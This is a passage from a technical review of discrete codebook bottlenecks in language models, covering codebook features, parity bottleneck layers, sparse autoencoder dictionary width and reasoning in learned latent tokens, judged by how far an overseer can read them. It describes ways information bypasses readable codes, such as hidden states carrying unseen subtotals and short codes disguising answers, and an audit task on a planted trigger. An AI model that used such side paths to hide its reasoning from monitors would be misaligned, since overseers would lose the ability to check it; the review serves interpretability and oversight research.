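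The approach worked best on the simplest models. In the four-head model, one head responded to repetition in the same way, but another that Murphy examined did not. Murphy notes that communication in these models is still much sparser than in models that perform nearly as well as an ordinary transformer. Training a separate model for each penalty strength also takes a lot of compute, whereas Peng and colleagues could save a series of encoders from one run.

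An overseer who read only the penalised messages would miss most of what determines the answer, since the patches reached 69.2% accuracy without communicating. In Murphy's models, patches can exchange information only through these messages, but the penalty doesn't apply to the processing within each patch or to its route to the final classification. A high penalty makes the messages easier to understand partly by reducing how much they contribute to that classification.

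## Language models with codebooks in their hidden layers

A language model computes its answer over many layers, so it has no single obvious place for a bottleneck. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) puts codebooks inside the layers. Its largest model has only 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards, but it is one of the few studies to vary the capacity of the codebooks and measure the effect on accuracy.

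### How codebook features work

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Both add their output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream.

Tamkin and colleagues place a codebook at the output of each head, each MLP, or both. The codebook compares the output vector with every code by direction, ignoring length. It then picks the $k$ most similar codes and passes on their sum:

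$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen codes. The paper writes the codebook size as $C$, not $K$. The $k$ codes are all different and their order makes no difference, so the nominal capacity is

$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

One code chosen from 10,000 carries 13.3 bits, a set of eight carries 91 bits, and a set of 100 carries 804 bits. Even at 4 bits per number, a vector of 1,024 numbers holds 4,096 bits.

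A code is either on or off, so its activation strength can't carry hidden information. The drawback is that the network needs several codes to represent a graded property, such as how positive a sentence is.

Tamkin and colleagues start with an ordinary pretrained model, add the codebooks, and continue training the whole network to predict the next token. They use the straight-through estimator and an extra loss term that keeps the codes close to the vectors they replace. When they froze the rest of the network and trained only the codebooks, accuracy on Wikipedia text was 31%, compared with 46% when they trained everything, so the rest of the network has to adapt. The readable network is therefore a new one, and an overseer who studies it learns about the original only indirectly.

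Whether information can bypass the codebooks depends on where they are placed. When every attention head and every MLP has a codebook, the layers add only codes to the residual stream. The MLPs can still add unrestricted vectors if only the heads have codebooks, but information passed between tokens must go through codes because only attention heads move it.

### Bits and accuracy on a state machine

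Tamkin and colleagues generated data from a simulated machine with 100 numbered states so that they would know in advance what the codes should represent. Each state has ten possible successors, all equally likely. The model receives a run such as 18, 00, 39 as single digits, so it has to learn which digits form a state and which states can follow. State accuracy is the percentage of moves in the model's generated sequences that the machine allows. Random moves would score 10%.

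The model has four layers, each with four heads and one MLP, so it has 20 codebooks when every head and MLP has one. The bits in the table come from the formula above.

| Codes chosen, k | Codebook size, C | Bits per codebook per token | State accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 63.7% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 39 | 76.3% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 184 | 91.5% |
| 128 | 20,000 | 1,112 | 95.8% |
| No codebooks | – | – | 96.8% |

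Accuracy rises with capacity, but with diminishing returns. Increasing capacity from 13 to 184 bits added 28 percentage points, and the next 928 bits added only four.

We can't separate the effects of $k$ and $C$ using this table, because both change from row to row. Between the first two rows, $k$ quadruples while $C$ falls to a fifth. Only the last two rows have the same $C$, so the gain between them comes from message length alone.

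It's also doubtful that the last row describes much of a bottleneck. With an embedding size of 128 and four heads, each head outputs 32 numbers, or 512 bits at 16 bits per number. The nominal capacity of 1,112 bits is more than twice that.

When only the attention heads had codebooks, one code out of 2,000 (11 bits) was enough to reach 96.4%. The unrestricted MLPs presumably made up for the narrow codes.

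Next-token accuracy reflected little of the damage. It was 45.3% in the model with the tightest bottleneck and 46.4% in the model with no codebooks. Even a perfect model's accuracy would be limited, because it can't know which of ten equally likely states comes next.

### What the codes stood for

In the last three MLPs of the $k=1$ model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for particular states, such as one that is active on the 0 of state 40. They also found codes for a state combined with the first digit of the next state, and there are 686 such combinations. Each MLP has only 128 neurons, so the network can't give each of these features its own neuron.

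The researchers used the state codes as detectors and compared each with the best single neuron, set to catch the same share of the state's occurrences. When a code was active, its state was present 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the neurons. This comparison covers only codes that had already turned out to track states. The researchers could see no pattern in other codes.

The 97.1% precision comes from the model with the tightest bottleneck, which is also the least accurate in the table and makes an illegal move more than a third of the time. Nobody measured the precision of the codes at $k = 4$, 16 or 128, so the experiment shows how accuracy changes with $k$ but measures legibility at only one value. There is reason to expect legibility to fall as $k$ rises, because a single code has to describe the whole output of its component, whereas 128 codes can describe it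 in combinations that make sense only when read together. Tamkin and colleagues suggest, for example, that codes 1 and 2 together might represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars.

In the later layers, more codes stood for several states at once. The states that shared a code tended to have similar successors, so the network seems to merge states that call for similar predictions. These merged codes would be ambiguous to a reader trying to identify what the model has just processed, but they might be more useful than separate codes for predicting its next output.

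Only 13,855 of the 200,000 codes in the 20 codebooks appeared on test data, much as in the image models with codebook collapse. The unused codes apparently still helped during training, because models that started with fewer codes were less accurate.

### The cost on ordinary text

The trade-off was steeper on real text. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer, 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles (the WikiText-103 dataset). The model predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time without codebooks, but only 46.7% of the time with codebooks on the attention heads and $k=8$. That is about the same accuracy as a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks (46.8%).

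Raising $k$ from 8 to 64 recovered just under half of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 48.4%. Assuming the default codebook size of 10,000, each codebook's capacity rose from 91 to 554 bits.

More capacity per codebook did not help when the codebooks were placed in a worse location. With codebooks on the MLPs and $k=100$, or 804 bits, accuracy was only 42.5%. Splitting each MLP's output into 16 pieces, each with its own smaller codebook, raised accuracy to 48.5%. This is consistent with the rate formula that Binucci and Banelli derived for Gaussian features, in which a single code for many dimensions is very inefficient.

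The drop in accuracy also depends on how hard the text is. A one-layer model trained on simple children's stories reached 57.9% accuracy with attention codebooks and $k=8$, compared with 59.3% without codebooks. MLP codebooks with $k=100$ did not lower its accuracy.

The codebooks also slow the model down, because every head has to compare its output with thousands of codes. The 410-million-parameter model generated text at about half its normal speed with a fast search method, and at less than a third without one.

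The codes in these models corresponded to things as varied as months, names starting with B, units of area and mentions of fighting. Some codes were active near the relevant word instead of on it. For example, one code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it. A reader who looked only at the words where a code was active could easily miss the pattern.

In the story model, a few codes were active very often and most were active only rarely, so a person interpreting the codes could start with the common ones. Words in a language follow a similar pattern, but the image codes that Chan and colleagues studied did not.

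### What the steering tests prove

A code that is active whenever the text is about football might still have no effect on what the model writes. Tamkin and colleagues used the state machine to test precisely whether codes affect the model's output. They replaced the codes for the current state with those for another state and compared the model's next-token predictions with the ones it normally makes in that other state. Across 500 random swaps, changing the codes in the MLPs made the predictions almost match those for the new state.

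This is strong evidence, because the dictionary predicted a whole distribution of outcomes and the model then produced it. However, changing a single MLP had much less effect, because several layers store the same information. An overseer who corrected one wrong code would probably not correct the model's behaviour.

For the Wikipedia model, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in a passage and kept those whose examples shared a topic. They then switched these codes on while the model generated text. In the milder version, topic codes replaced only the least similar of the eight codes in each codebook. In the stronger version, eight copies of one topic code replaced all eight. The table gives the share of texts that mentioned the topic.

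| Topic | Topic codes found | Heads containing them | No steering | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 18 | 4 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 18 | 8 | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 12 | 5 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 17 | 11 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes can push the model towards a topic. *Codebook Features* (2024), the conference version of the paper, adds that activating codes can change the gender of the pronouns the model writes.

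The stronger version is less informative than its high percentages suggest, because eight copies of one code put the network in a state it never reaches in normal operation, where the eight codes are always different. The milder version is closer to normal use, and its effect on films and songs was modest. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the count for songs rose from eight texts to 13.

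The scoring was also crude. Any text containing the word "game" counted as being about video games, including one about a football game.

Steering tests whether a code is enough to cause a behaviour. It doesn't test whether the model needs the code, which would require switching it off, or whether the code does anything else. An overseer who relied on these codes to detect a topic would need to know both.

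Topics were also split among several codes within the same head. The 18 codes for video games were in only four heads, an average of four or five per head. Some of these codes may mark finer distinctions, such as reviews and release dates, but someone monitoring the topic would have to watch all 18.

### Codebooks that only describe the model

Another approach trains a codebook on a language model's recorded activations without changing the model, so the codebook's size has no effect on the model's accuracy. But because the model doesn't use the codes in its computation, they may leave out information that it does use.

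Garg and colleagues' codebook is of this kind. It assigns each word one code based on the model's activations at a lower layer (the eighth, for RoBERTa), and a decoder uses the codes to rebuild the activations at a higher layer (the twelfth). Garg and colleagues hoped that spanning several layers would avoid learning the same feature again at each layer.

They tried five codebook sizes, from $K=50$ to 1,200, and consider 400 the best balance. They argue that a codebook of 50 forces several concepts to share a code, while codebooks of 800 and 1,200 may split a concept across several codes. Removing the most influential word's code also did the most damage at 400, though only by a small margin.

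*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a second sweep, using a similar method on news articles. Removing a code changed the model's answer in 82% of cases at $K=200$, 88% at 400 and 79% at 800.

The agreement on 400 is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because the two teams overlap, both sweeps used RoBERTa, and 400 was already the number of clusters in the older method that both teams compared theirs with. Neither sweep measured legibility. Garg and colleagues' annotators saw word clouds from a codebook of 400 and from the older clusters, but not from a codebook of 50 or 1,200.

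Other design choices can matter as much as codebook size. With $K$ fixed at 400, Garg and colleagues compared three ways of initializing the codes and asked language models to judge how well the resulting concepts explained each prediction. Codebooks initialized from clusters of real activations won about 60% of the comparisons, compared with 25% for those initialized from randomly chosen activations.

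### A wide bottleneck built in from the start

Adding codes to codebook features takes a lot of computation, since every component compares its output with every code. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, reduce this computation by generating the dictionary from a formula instead of learning it. The formula turns the bits of each entry's index number into a vector, which they call a feature. The vector's values are all the same size, and each is positive or negative depending on whether a certain count of ones is odd or even (its parity). The formula guarantees that any two features are nearly at right angles, so they interfere little with each other, and the network doesn't have to store or load the vectors.

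The search for active features is hierarchical. In the larger model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, each bottleneck first scores 2,048 general features and keeps 16. It then scores only the "children" of those 16 in a second level of 32,768 features, and keeps 32. The MLP in that layer receives only these 48 features.

Choosing the 48 features takes at most about 494 bits per layer, by the same formula as before, $\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$. But each feature also has a graded strength, and 48 strengths stored at 16 bits each could carry up to 768 more bits. The parity bottleneck is therefore sparse but not strictly discrete, and the formula undercounts the information that can pass through it.

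Mack and colleagues trained two models with bottlenecks from scratch and compared them with ordinary models. The larger one needed 20 billion tokens of text to do about as well as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, or 6.7 times as many. The smaller one, with about 200 million parameters, needed 9.4 times as many. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process. Altogether, they estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as long as for an ordinary model of similar ability. The fall from 9.4 to 6.7 in the larger model is encouraging, but results from two small models are weak evidence about a frontier model.

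The MLPs can't use information that is missing from the features, but attention heads can, because they still read the full residual stream. Mack and colleagues tried placing the bottleneck before attention instead and found the results less interpretable.

They compared the parity features with those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained afterwards to describe an ordinary model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The parity features were slightly better for detecting known concepts (0.80, against 0.79 and 0.77 for two kinds of SAE). Changing the model's answer on three simple tasks, such as choosing a pronoun, also took fewer edits with the parity features. But they scored lower on automated interpretability (0.80, against 0.86 and 0.89), which tests whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it is active.

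Automated interpretability is the closest of these measures to legibility, so the result counts against the bottleneck. But the measure has problems. Mack and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs fitted to networks with random weights scored nearly as well on it as SAEs fitted to trained networks.

They also tried a task that resembles an audit. They trained a model to write "confidential" after "deploy", then used its features to search for the 100 responsible documents hidden among 12,800 clean ones. The parity features did about as well as SAE features, but both had low precision.

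A third level, with 131,072 more features, lowered the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. Mack and colleagues tested interpretability only on models with two levels, so neither they nor Tamkin and colleagues showed how legibility changes with size.

The next table shows how many entries a person would have to read to cover everything, calculated from the published settings. Each parity feature counts as two entries because Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative strengths of the same feature usually mean unrelated things.

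| Model | Entries to learn | Codes or features to read |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer codebook, K = 400 | 400 | 1 per word |
| State-machine model, k = 1 | 200,000 (13,855 in use) | 20 per token |
| Parity model, 1.3 billion parameters | About 1.7 million | 1,152 per token |
| Wikipedia model, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 3.84 million | 3,072 per token |

The first row covers only one pair of layers, while the others cover the whole network, but the differences are still very large. A 100-token passage would take more than 300,000 look-ups in the Wikipedia model. A person could check a few chosen codes in such a model, but would need another model to read them all.

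### Wider dictionaries in sparse autoencoders

SAE features have graded strengths, so an SAE isn't a discrete bottleneck either. But its dictionary width plays much the same role as $K$, and researchers have studied the effects of increasing it.

The best-known effect is feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as text. A small SAE had one feature for it, while larger ones had separate features for digits, letters and other characters in base64. SAE training rewards using few features at once, so it favors a single feature for "digit in base64" over using two features, "base64" and "digit", together. The paper argues that this kind of training can't avoid splitting hierarchies, even when the model itself represents the general concept.

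Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes how features merge as the dictionary narrows, because one feature then has to help rebuild several things. It also describes absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some examples of its own concept. A feature for animals might not activate on dogs, for example, because a separate dog feature activates instead. This can mislead an overseer, since the animal feature looks clean in every example where it is active. Mack and colleagues found almost no absorption in their parity features.

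A codebook with $k=1$ necessarily has a similar problem, because each token gets exactly one code. If dogs have their own code, the code for animals can never be active on a dog. Choosing several codes at once removes this restriction but creates a huge number of combinations. Yu and colleagues got 1,834 different labels when they labelled the tokens in their news articles by the strongest SAE feature, and 176,251 when they used the set of the five strongest features.

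A larger SAE dictionary doesn't always cause feature splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs on a network with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. With a strong enough penalty on activity, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, the number kept rising, and with a very strong penalty, the features disappeared. The network was tiny and its task artificial, but the result fits the experiments on penalised codebooks, where the penalty could matter more than the number of codes.

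Researchers who choose a width by inspecting the features have tended to settle on a middle value. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared SAEs with dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations of a medical imaging model. The narrowest had broader features, the widest had fragmented and unused ones, and the paper recommends 16 times. This kind of choice depends on the researcher's judgment, which is one reason for interest in selecting a size by description length.

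Splitting can also distort tests of what a feature does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) checks features one at a time for a role in the model's computation. A smaller share passed in Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAE has 32,768 features, than in Gemma-2-9B, whose SAE has 16,384. The models differ in other ways too, but the paper shows how splitting could contribute to the gap. If several features share a concept, each feature's vector contains only part of it, so the feature's measured effect shrinks in proportion. An overseer who tested the features separately could conclude that none of them matters, even if the concept as a whole determines the model's answer.

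## Language models trained to reason in learned discrete tokens

A language model usually does better on hard problems if it first writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought. Generating this text one token at a time is slow and takes a lot of computation, and many of the tokens only keep the sentences grammatical. Several research groups have therefore trained models to reason in a short sequence of learned codes instead. Unlike Tamkin and colleagues' codes, which replaced unreadable vectors, these codes replace readable text, so an overseer could lose the ability to follow the model's reasoning.

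Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested an early version in *Token Assorted*, replacing only the opening of the reasoning. They trained a VQ-VAE to compress every 16 text tokens into one of 1,024 codes (10 bits). They then fine-tuned language models on reasoning in which codes replaced up to the first 256 tokens and the rest stayed as text. The reasoning became 17% shorter on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, rose by about four percentage points for a three-billion-parameter model.

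Three systems from 2026 replace the whole chain of thought, or nearly all of it.

### Sorting reasoning steps into operations

In *CIRF*, Lee, Shen and colleagues (2026) give each reasoning step one code, meant to represent the kind of operation the step performs. To build the codebook, they had two larger language models solve the training problems in numbered steps. They split the text at the step numbers and turned each step into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

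Steps from the same problem tend to have similar vectors because they share a subject, such as bananas. Lee and colleagues therefore subtracted the problem's average vector from each step's vector, so that the difference mostly reflected the operation. They trained a VQ codebook on these differences and added its codes to a language model's vocabulary. They then fine-tuned the model to write a code for each step, often followed by the step's result in ordinary text, and to give the answer after the last step.

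Without the subtraction, the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, fell from 71.2% to 42.1%.

Average accuracy rose with codebook size $K$ up to a moderate value, then fell. Lee and colleagues attribute this to merging in small codebooks and fragmentation in large ones. A large codebook also leaves the language model fewer training examples from which to learn each new code. For their other experiments, they chose $K$ from 32, 64, 128 and 256. The default seems to have been 32, since the published measurements for the default codebook and for $K=32$ are identical.

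As evidence of fragmentation, they report the highest cosine similarity between any two codes, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. It rose from 0.76 at $K=32$ to 0.84 at 128, 0.92 at 512 and 0.94 at 2,048. The largest codebook therefore has at least one pair of near-duplicates, but it may not have many more. The number of pairs grows from 496 to about 2.1 million over this range, so the closest pair would probably get closer even if duplicates were rare. The average similarity stayed near 0.01 throughout.

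Swapping similar codes, as Zhang and colleagues did with AtomDisc's two hydroxyl codes, would show whether a reader could safely treat them as one.

The evidence that people can read the codes is a list of five frequent codes, each with three example steps. Code 16 covers additions, such as adding the prices of a coat and shoes, code 3 covers subtractions, and code 25 covers choosing an answer from several options. These three are clear, but code 23 covers both multiplication and division, so a reader can't tell from the code which operation the model is about to do. Code 18, labelled "commonsense", covers facts about subjects as different as attics, beaches and army captains.

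Lee and colleagues picked and labelled these codes themselves. The examples also show only how the codebook sorts steps that other models wrote. When the fine-tuned model generates code 16, it might not then add. One could test this by replacing code 16 with code 3 and checking whether the result changes from a sum to a difference, but the paper reports no such test.

### The numbers stay in ordinary text

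The average GSM8K problem takes 3.95 codes, compared with 194.8 tokens of written reasoning. But the 3.95 excludes the result tokens, the short pieces of text that follow the codes. These contain the numbers to add, which the code for addition doesn't specify.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the model depends on the results by pruning them from the training data. They repeatedly removed the result that mattered least for predicting the answer, until the importance of every remaining result exceeded a set threshold. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

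| Task | Written reasoning | Codes and all results | Some results pruned | More results pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.7% | 71.2% | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| Coin Flip | 98.7% | 83.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.8% | 87.0% | 86.8% | 87.0% |

On GSM8K, the heavier pruning lowered the score by 16.5 points. On Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of possible flips, the score fell about 21 points with either amount of pruning. Both tasks require the model to keep track of something that changes from step to step. Pruning made almost no difference on CommonsenseQA, which mostly requires the model to recall facts.

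Reasoning in learned codes did much worse than written reasoning on GSM8K, but it cut the time per problem from 4.8 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

Pruning removes the part of the message that is easiest for an overseer to read. It keeps a result if the model needs it, whether or not the overseer does. If the model can compute a subtotal internally, pruning is likely to remove that subtotal from the message, and the overseer can no longer check it.

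Lee and colleagues found that exposing the model to written reasoning could make the codes' representations collapse, because the model tended to reason in words instead. Adding text to make the message easier to follow may therefore make the codes less meaningful.

### Codes made from pictures of text

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) introduces Discrete Latent Reasoning, a method that leaves out the intermediate text altogether. It first turns written reasoning into an image. The encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads documents, compresses the image into a short series of vectors. The method then adds random noise to each vector and replaces it with the nearest of 10,000 codes, while a decoder learns to rebuild the text from the codes.

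Chang and colleagues then train a language model to generate codes itself before it answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each code describes part of a compressed page and need not match a step of reasoning, so there is no reason to expect a code for "addition".

On GSM8K-Aug, an expanded version of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 62.2% using an average of 6.5 codes. The same model scored 83.1% when fine-tuned to write out its reasoning, which took about 120 tokens, and 27.4% when fine-tuned to answer immediately. The codes therefore recovered a little over 60% of the benefit of written reasoning.

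On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the codes recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy gained from written reasoning. The model scored 19.3% with codes, 52.3% with written reasoning and 9.2% with neither. Limited capacity may be part of the reason. An arbitrary seven-digit number takes about 23 bits, and the average GSM-Hard message of seven codes has a nominal capacity of 93 bits, enough for only four such numbers.

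Chang and colleagues tried codebooks of 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 codes. Accuracy on all four of their grade-school benchmarks rose as the codebook grew to 10,000 codes, then levelled off, with occasional small drops. They suspect that large codebooks contain many underused codes. Doubling $K$ also adds little capacity, only one bit per code, or six or seven bits per GSM8K-Aug problem.

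Message length had a clearer effect. Halving the font size in the images cut the average message from 5.2 codes to 2.8, and average accuracy before reinforcement learning fell from 57.3% to 51.7%. Forcing the fully trained model to stop after four codes lowered its accuracy by 12.4 points. Stopping it after ten still lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, although its average message had only 5.4 codes, so a minority of problems seem to need much longer messages.

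Longer messages are not always better, though. When Chang and colleagues replaced the document encoder with a general-purpose image encoder, messages grew to 31.4 codes but accuracy fell to 54.2%. The document encoder evidently conveyed more useful information in far fewer codes.

### Reading codes through a trained decoder

Nobody has written a dictionary for these 10,000 codes. Instead, the decoder translates a whole message into a paragraph of text.

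The decoder sees the codes but not the question, so some of its mistakes suggest what the codes contain. In one problem, Eliza earns \$10 an hour for 40 hours and a higher rate for five hours of overtime. The decoded text has the name Ethan instead, but the correct calculations, $40 \times 10 = 400$ and $5 \times 12 = 60$. The codes probably contain these numbers, which the decoder is unlikely to have guessed, but not her name. In other examples, metres become miles, and 45 slices of pizza become 45 people at a party.

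Su and colleagues' decoder receives the question along with the codes, so a correct name in its output may have come from the question. This makes the output weaker evidence about what the codes contain.

Another of Chang and colleagues' examples is harder to interpret. A lemon tree costs \$90 to plant and \$3 a year to look after, and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for \$1.50 each. The question is how many years it will take to start making money. The decoded text multiplies the \$90 planting cost by the price of a lemon to get \$135, then multiplies by 12. The model's answer is 1, which is correct.

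Chang and colleagues call this noise in the reconstruction. But the decoded text also uses the wrong operations, and a reader can't tell why. The codes may contain sound reasoning that the decoder garbled, or they may contain nonsense, in which case the model may have worked out the answer from the question alone.

The decoder learns to reproduce the written reasoning from which the codes came, not to describe how the model uses them. Decoded text can therefore show that the codes contain certain information, but not that the model used it. A stop-gradient prevents the decoder's training from affecting the language model. During reinforcement learning, the decoder stays frozen while the model continues to change, so the translation could become less accurate.

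One of the rewards partly addresses this. A second language model receives the question and the decoded text, and the first model earns a reward if the second gets the right answer. Adding this reward raised accuracy on GSM8K-Aug from 59.6% to 63.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B, a version of the model that also accepts images. However, the second model may not need the decoded text to solve the problem. The reward also favours codes whose decoded text leads to the right answer, whether or not the first model reasoned that way.

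*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasoning, which contains the information that the answer requires, from necessary reasoning, which the model relies on. The second model's success shows at most that the decoded text is sufficient.

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) argues that a separate decoder creates a gap between the model that reasons and the model that explains, so it trains one model to do both. GPT-4o scored how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the final answer, from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.5 when the answer was right and 0.26 when it was wrong. This is some evidence that the text reflects the reasoning, but a model could also generate a matching argument from its answer alone.

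A better test would intervene on the reasoning itself, as two papers do for reasoning in continuous vectors. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tests whether changing or erasing hidden reasoning steps changes the answer, and finds that models respond less to such changes when their reasoning becomes fully latent, with no written steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which has the same first author as the work on Discrete Latent Reasoning, tests whether manipulating hidden reasoning changes the output predictably.

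Discrete codes should make this kind of test easier. A researcher could replace one code, decode the new message, and check whether the model's answer changes to match the new text. Chang and colleagues don't report trying this.

Their evidence that people can follow the decoded text consists of six examples, and the model's final answer is correct in all of them. On GSM-Hard, the source of the lemon tree problem, the model is wrong about four times in five. An overseer most needs to understand the codes when the answer is wrong, but none of the examples shows decoded text from a wrong answer.

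### Tokens that start without a meaning

CIRF and Discrete Latent Reasoning both get their codes by compressing written reasoning. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduces Abstract Chain-of-Thought, whose codes are 64 new tokens with arbitrary names such as M and BA. The tokens' vectors are random at first, so any meaning has to develop during training.

Each training example contains a prompt, written reasoning, a run of the new tokens, and the answer, in that order. The new tokens can attend to the written reasoning, but the answer can attend only to the prompt and the new tokens. Information from the written reasoning can therefore reach the answer only through the positions of the new tokens. The model then trains to generate the new tokens from the prompt alone. After three rounds of both kinds of training, reinforcement learning refines the token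 sequences.

This method came much closer to the accuracy of written reasoning than the other two did on their own maths tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% using an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. With written reasoning and similar training, it scored 92.6% using 1,671 tokens. Not all the reasoning is in the codes, because the answer is free text and, in the published examples, sometimes includes a little working, such as half the perimeter of a triangle before its area.

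Ramji and colleagues tested codebooks from 1 to 512 tokens, doubling the size each time. As the codebook grew, performance on all three main benchmarks improved, levelled off and then declined slightly. The peak was clearest on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several articles. HotpotQA scores rose almost steadily with each doubling up to 64 tokens and then fell. The researchers chose 64 as the best size overall.

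They also cut messages short during testing. The model normally generates up to 128 codes.

| Codes allowed | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full message | 90.8% | 60.6% | 58.6 |
| 64 | 87.1% | 57.0% | 54.8 |
| 48 | 86.4% | 56.1% | 54.0 |
| 32 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 52.4 |

The model scored lower with shorter messages on every benchmark, including AlpacaEval, which tests responses to everyday requests. However, the model had not trained with these limits, so the scores of a model that had learned to use only 32 codes might drop less.

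Ramji and colleagues didn't publish a dictionary of the codes or test whether people could read them. They report that reinforcement learning makes code use very uneven, with frequencies that roughly follow a power law, as word frequencies do. They take this as a sign that the codes stand for reusable concepts. That's possible, but random typing on a keyboard with a space bar also produces "words" with roughly power-law frequencies.

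Ramji and colleagues found that shuffling the codes lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.8 points, which they see as evidence that the model combines codes in meaningful sequences. Accuracy evidently depends on the order of the codes, but a shuffled message is also unlike the ones the model was trained on, and the test doesn't show what any code means. They recommend the method for settings where people don't need to read the intermediate reasoning.

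### Related sweeps of size and length

Other work finds a similar levelling off, though not always with a strict discrete bottleneck. In *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 23.0% to 25.0% by increasing a codebook from 128 entries to 512, and found no further gain at 1,024. Their model receives continuous mixtures of the entries, so the number of entries doesn't limit its capacity in the usual way. The paper's formula, as written, makes these mixtures independent of the question, but its plots show them varying from one problem to another.

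The best size can also depend on the measure. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict discrete codes for upcoming stretches of text. Changing the codebook size had little effect on performance on the tested tasks but significantly affected how well the model predicted text. A larger codebook can record finer details, but its codes are harder to predict.

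Performance can also peak at an intermediate message length. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026), the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 42.5% to 48.4% as the number of latent tokens grew to 256, then fell at 512. The paper suggests that using more tokens well may require more training. *ImgCoT* (2026) finds the same pattern and reports that models with too many latent tokens often produced corrupted or incoherent output. It proposes that this happens because the number of possible messages grows rapidly while the training data stays the same. If so, the best length would increase with more data.

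### What else reaches the answer

CIRF's nominal capacity figure is for $K=32$ and excludes the result text. At $K=256$, the figure would be 32 bits.

| System | Codebook size | Codes per problem | Nominal bits per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRF, GSM8K | 32 | 3.95 | 20 |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning, GSM8K-Aug | 10,000 | 6.5 | 86 |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 64 | Up to 128 | Up to 768 |

A whole number below 1,000 takes 10 bits, so 20 bits is enough to contain the answer to a typical grade-school math problem. A short message could therefore be a disguised answer instead of a plan for finding it.

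The answer can also depend on far more information than the codes contain. At each code's position, the model computes a vector in every layer, called a hidden state. When the model writes the answer, its attention heads use these hidden states, not just the codes' identities. In Qwen3-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, while one of Ramji and colleagues' codes has 6 bits.

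Their training procedure shows that the hidden states can help the model answer even when the codes reveal nothing about the solution. In the first round, the researchers choose the codes at random, but the hidden states at those positions still contain information about the written reasoning, which can improve the answer. The paper's formula for the bottleneck therefore limits information by the hidden states rather than the codes.

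After training, the written reasoning is absent, so the hidden states depend only on the prompt and the codes. Someone with a copy of the model could recompute these states exactly, but a person reading the codes would not see what the states contain. For example, the model could calculate a subtotal at one position and use it in the answer without generating a code for it. Every extra code gives the model another position to compute in, whatever the code means.

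The model also generates its answer from the prompt, not only from the codes. Ramji and colleagues' model scored 90.8% on MATH-500, and still scored 82.8% when its codes were shuffled. A version fine-tuned to answer without any reasoning scored 85.8%. Most of the model's accuracy therefore doesn't seem to depend on the order of the codes, or on having codes at all.

The same side paths exist in CIRF and Discrete Latent Reasoning, so the figures of 20 and 86 bits measure how much an overseer can see, not how much information reaches the answer. The codes would be a true bottleneck only if a separate model had to answer from them without seeing the question. Accuracy would then probably fall sharply, at least in CIRF without its result text, because the codes for operations don't include the numbers.

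### What a blind test would need

None of the three papers tested whether a person could use the codes to predict what the model would do. A blind test would need readers who had no part in labelling the codes, and a random sample of messages that included rare codes and problems the model got wrong.

The prompt makes this harder to test because many people can solve a grade-school problem without the model's reasoning. Readers should therefore predict the model's answer, even when it is wrong. One group would see only the question, and another would also see the codes and either a dictionary or decoded text. The difference between their scores would show how much the codes help. A third group could see codes from a different problem, to check whether anything that looks like reasoning persuades readers.

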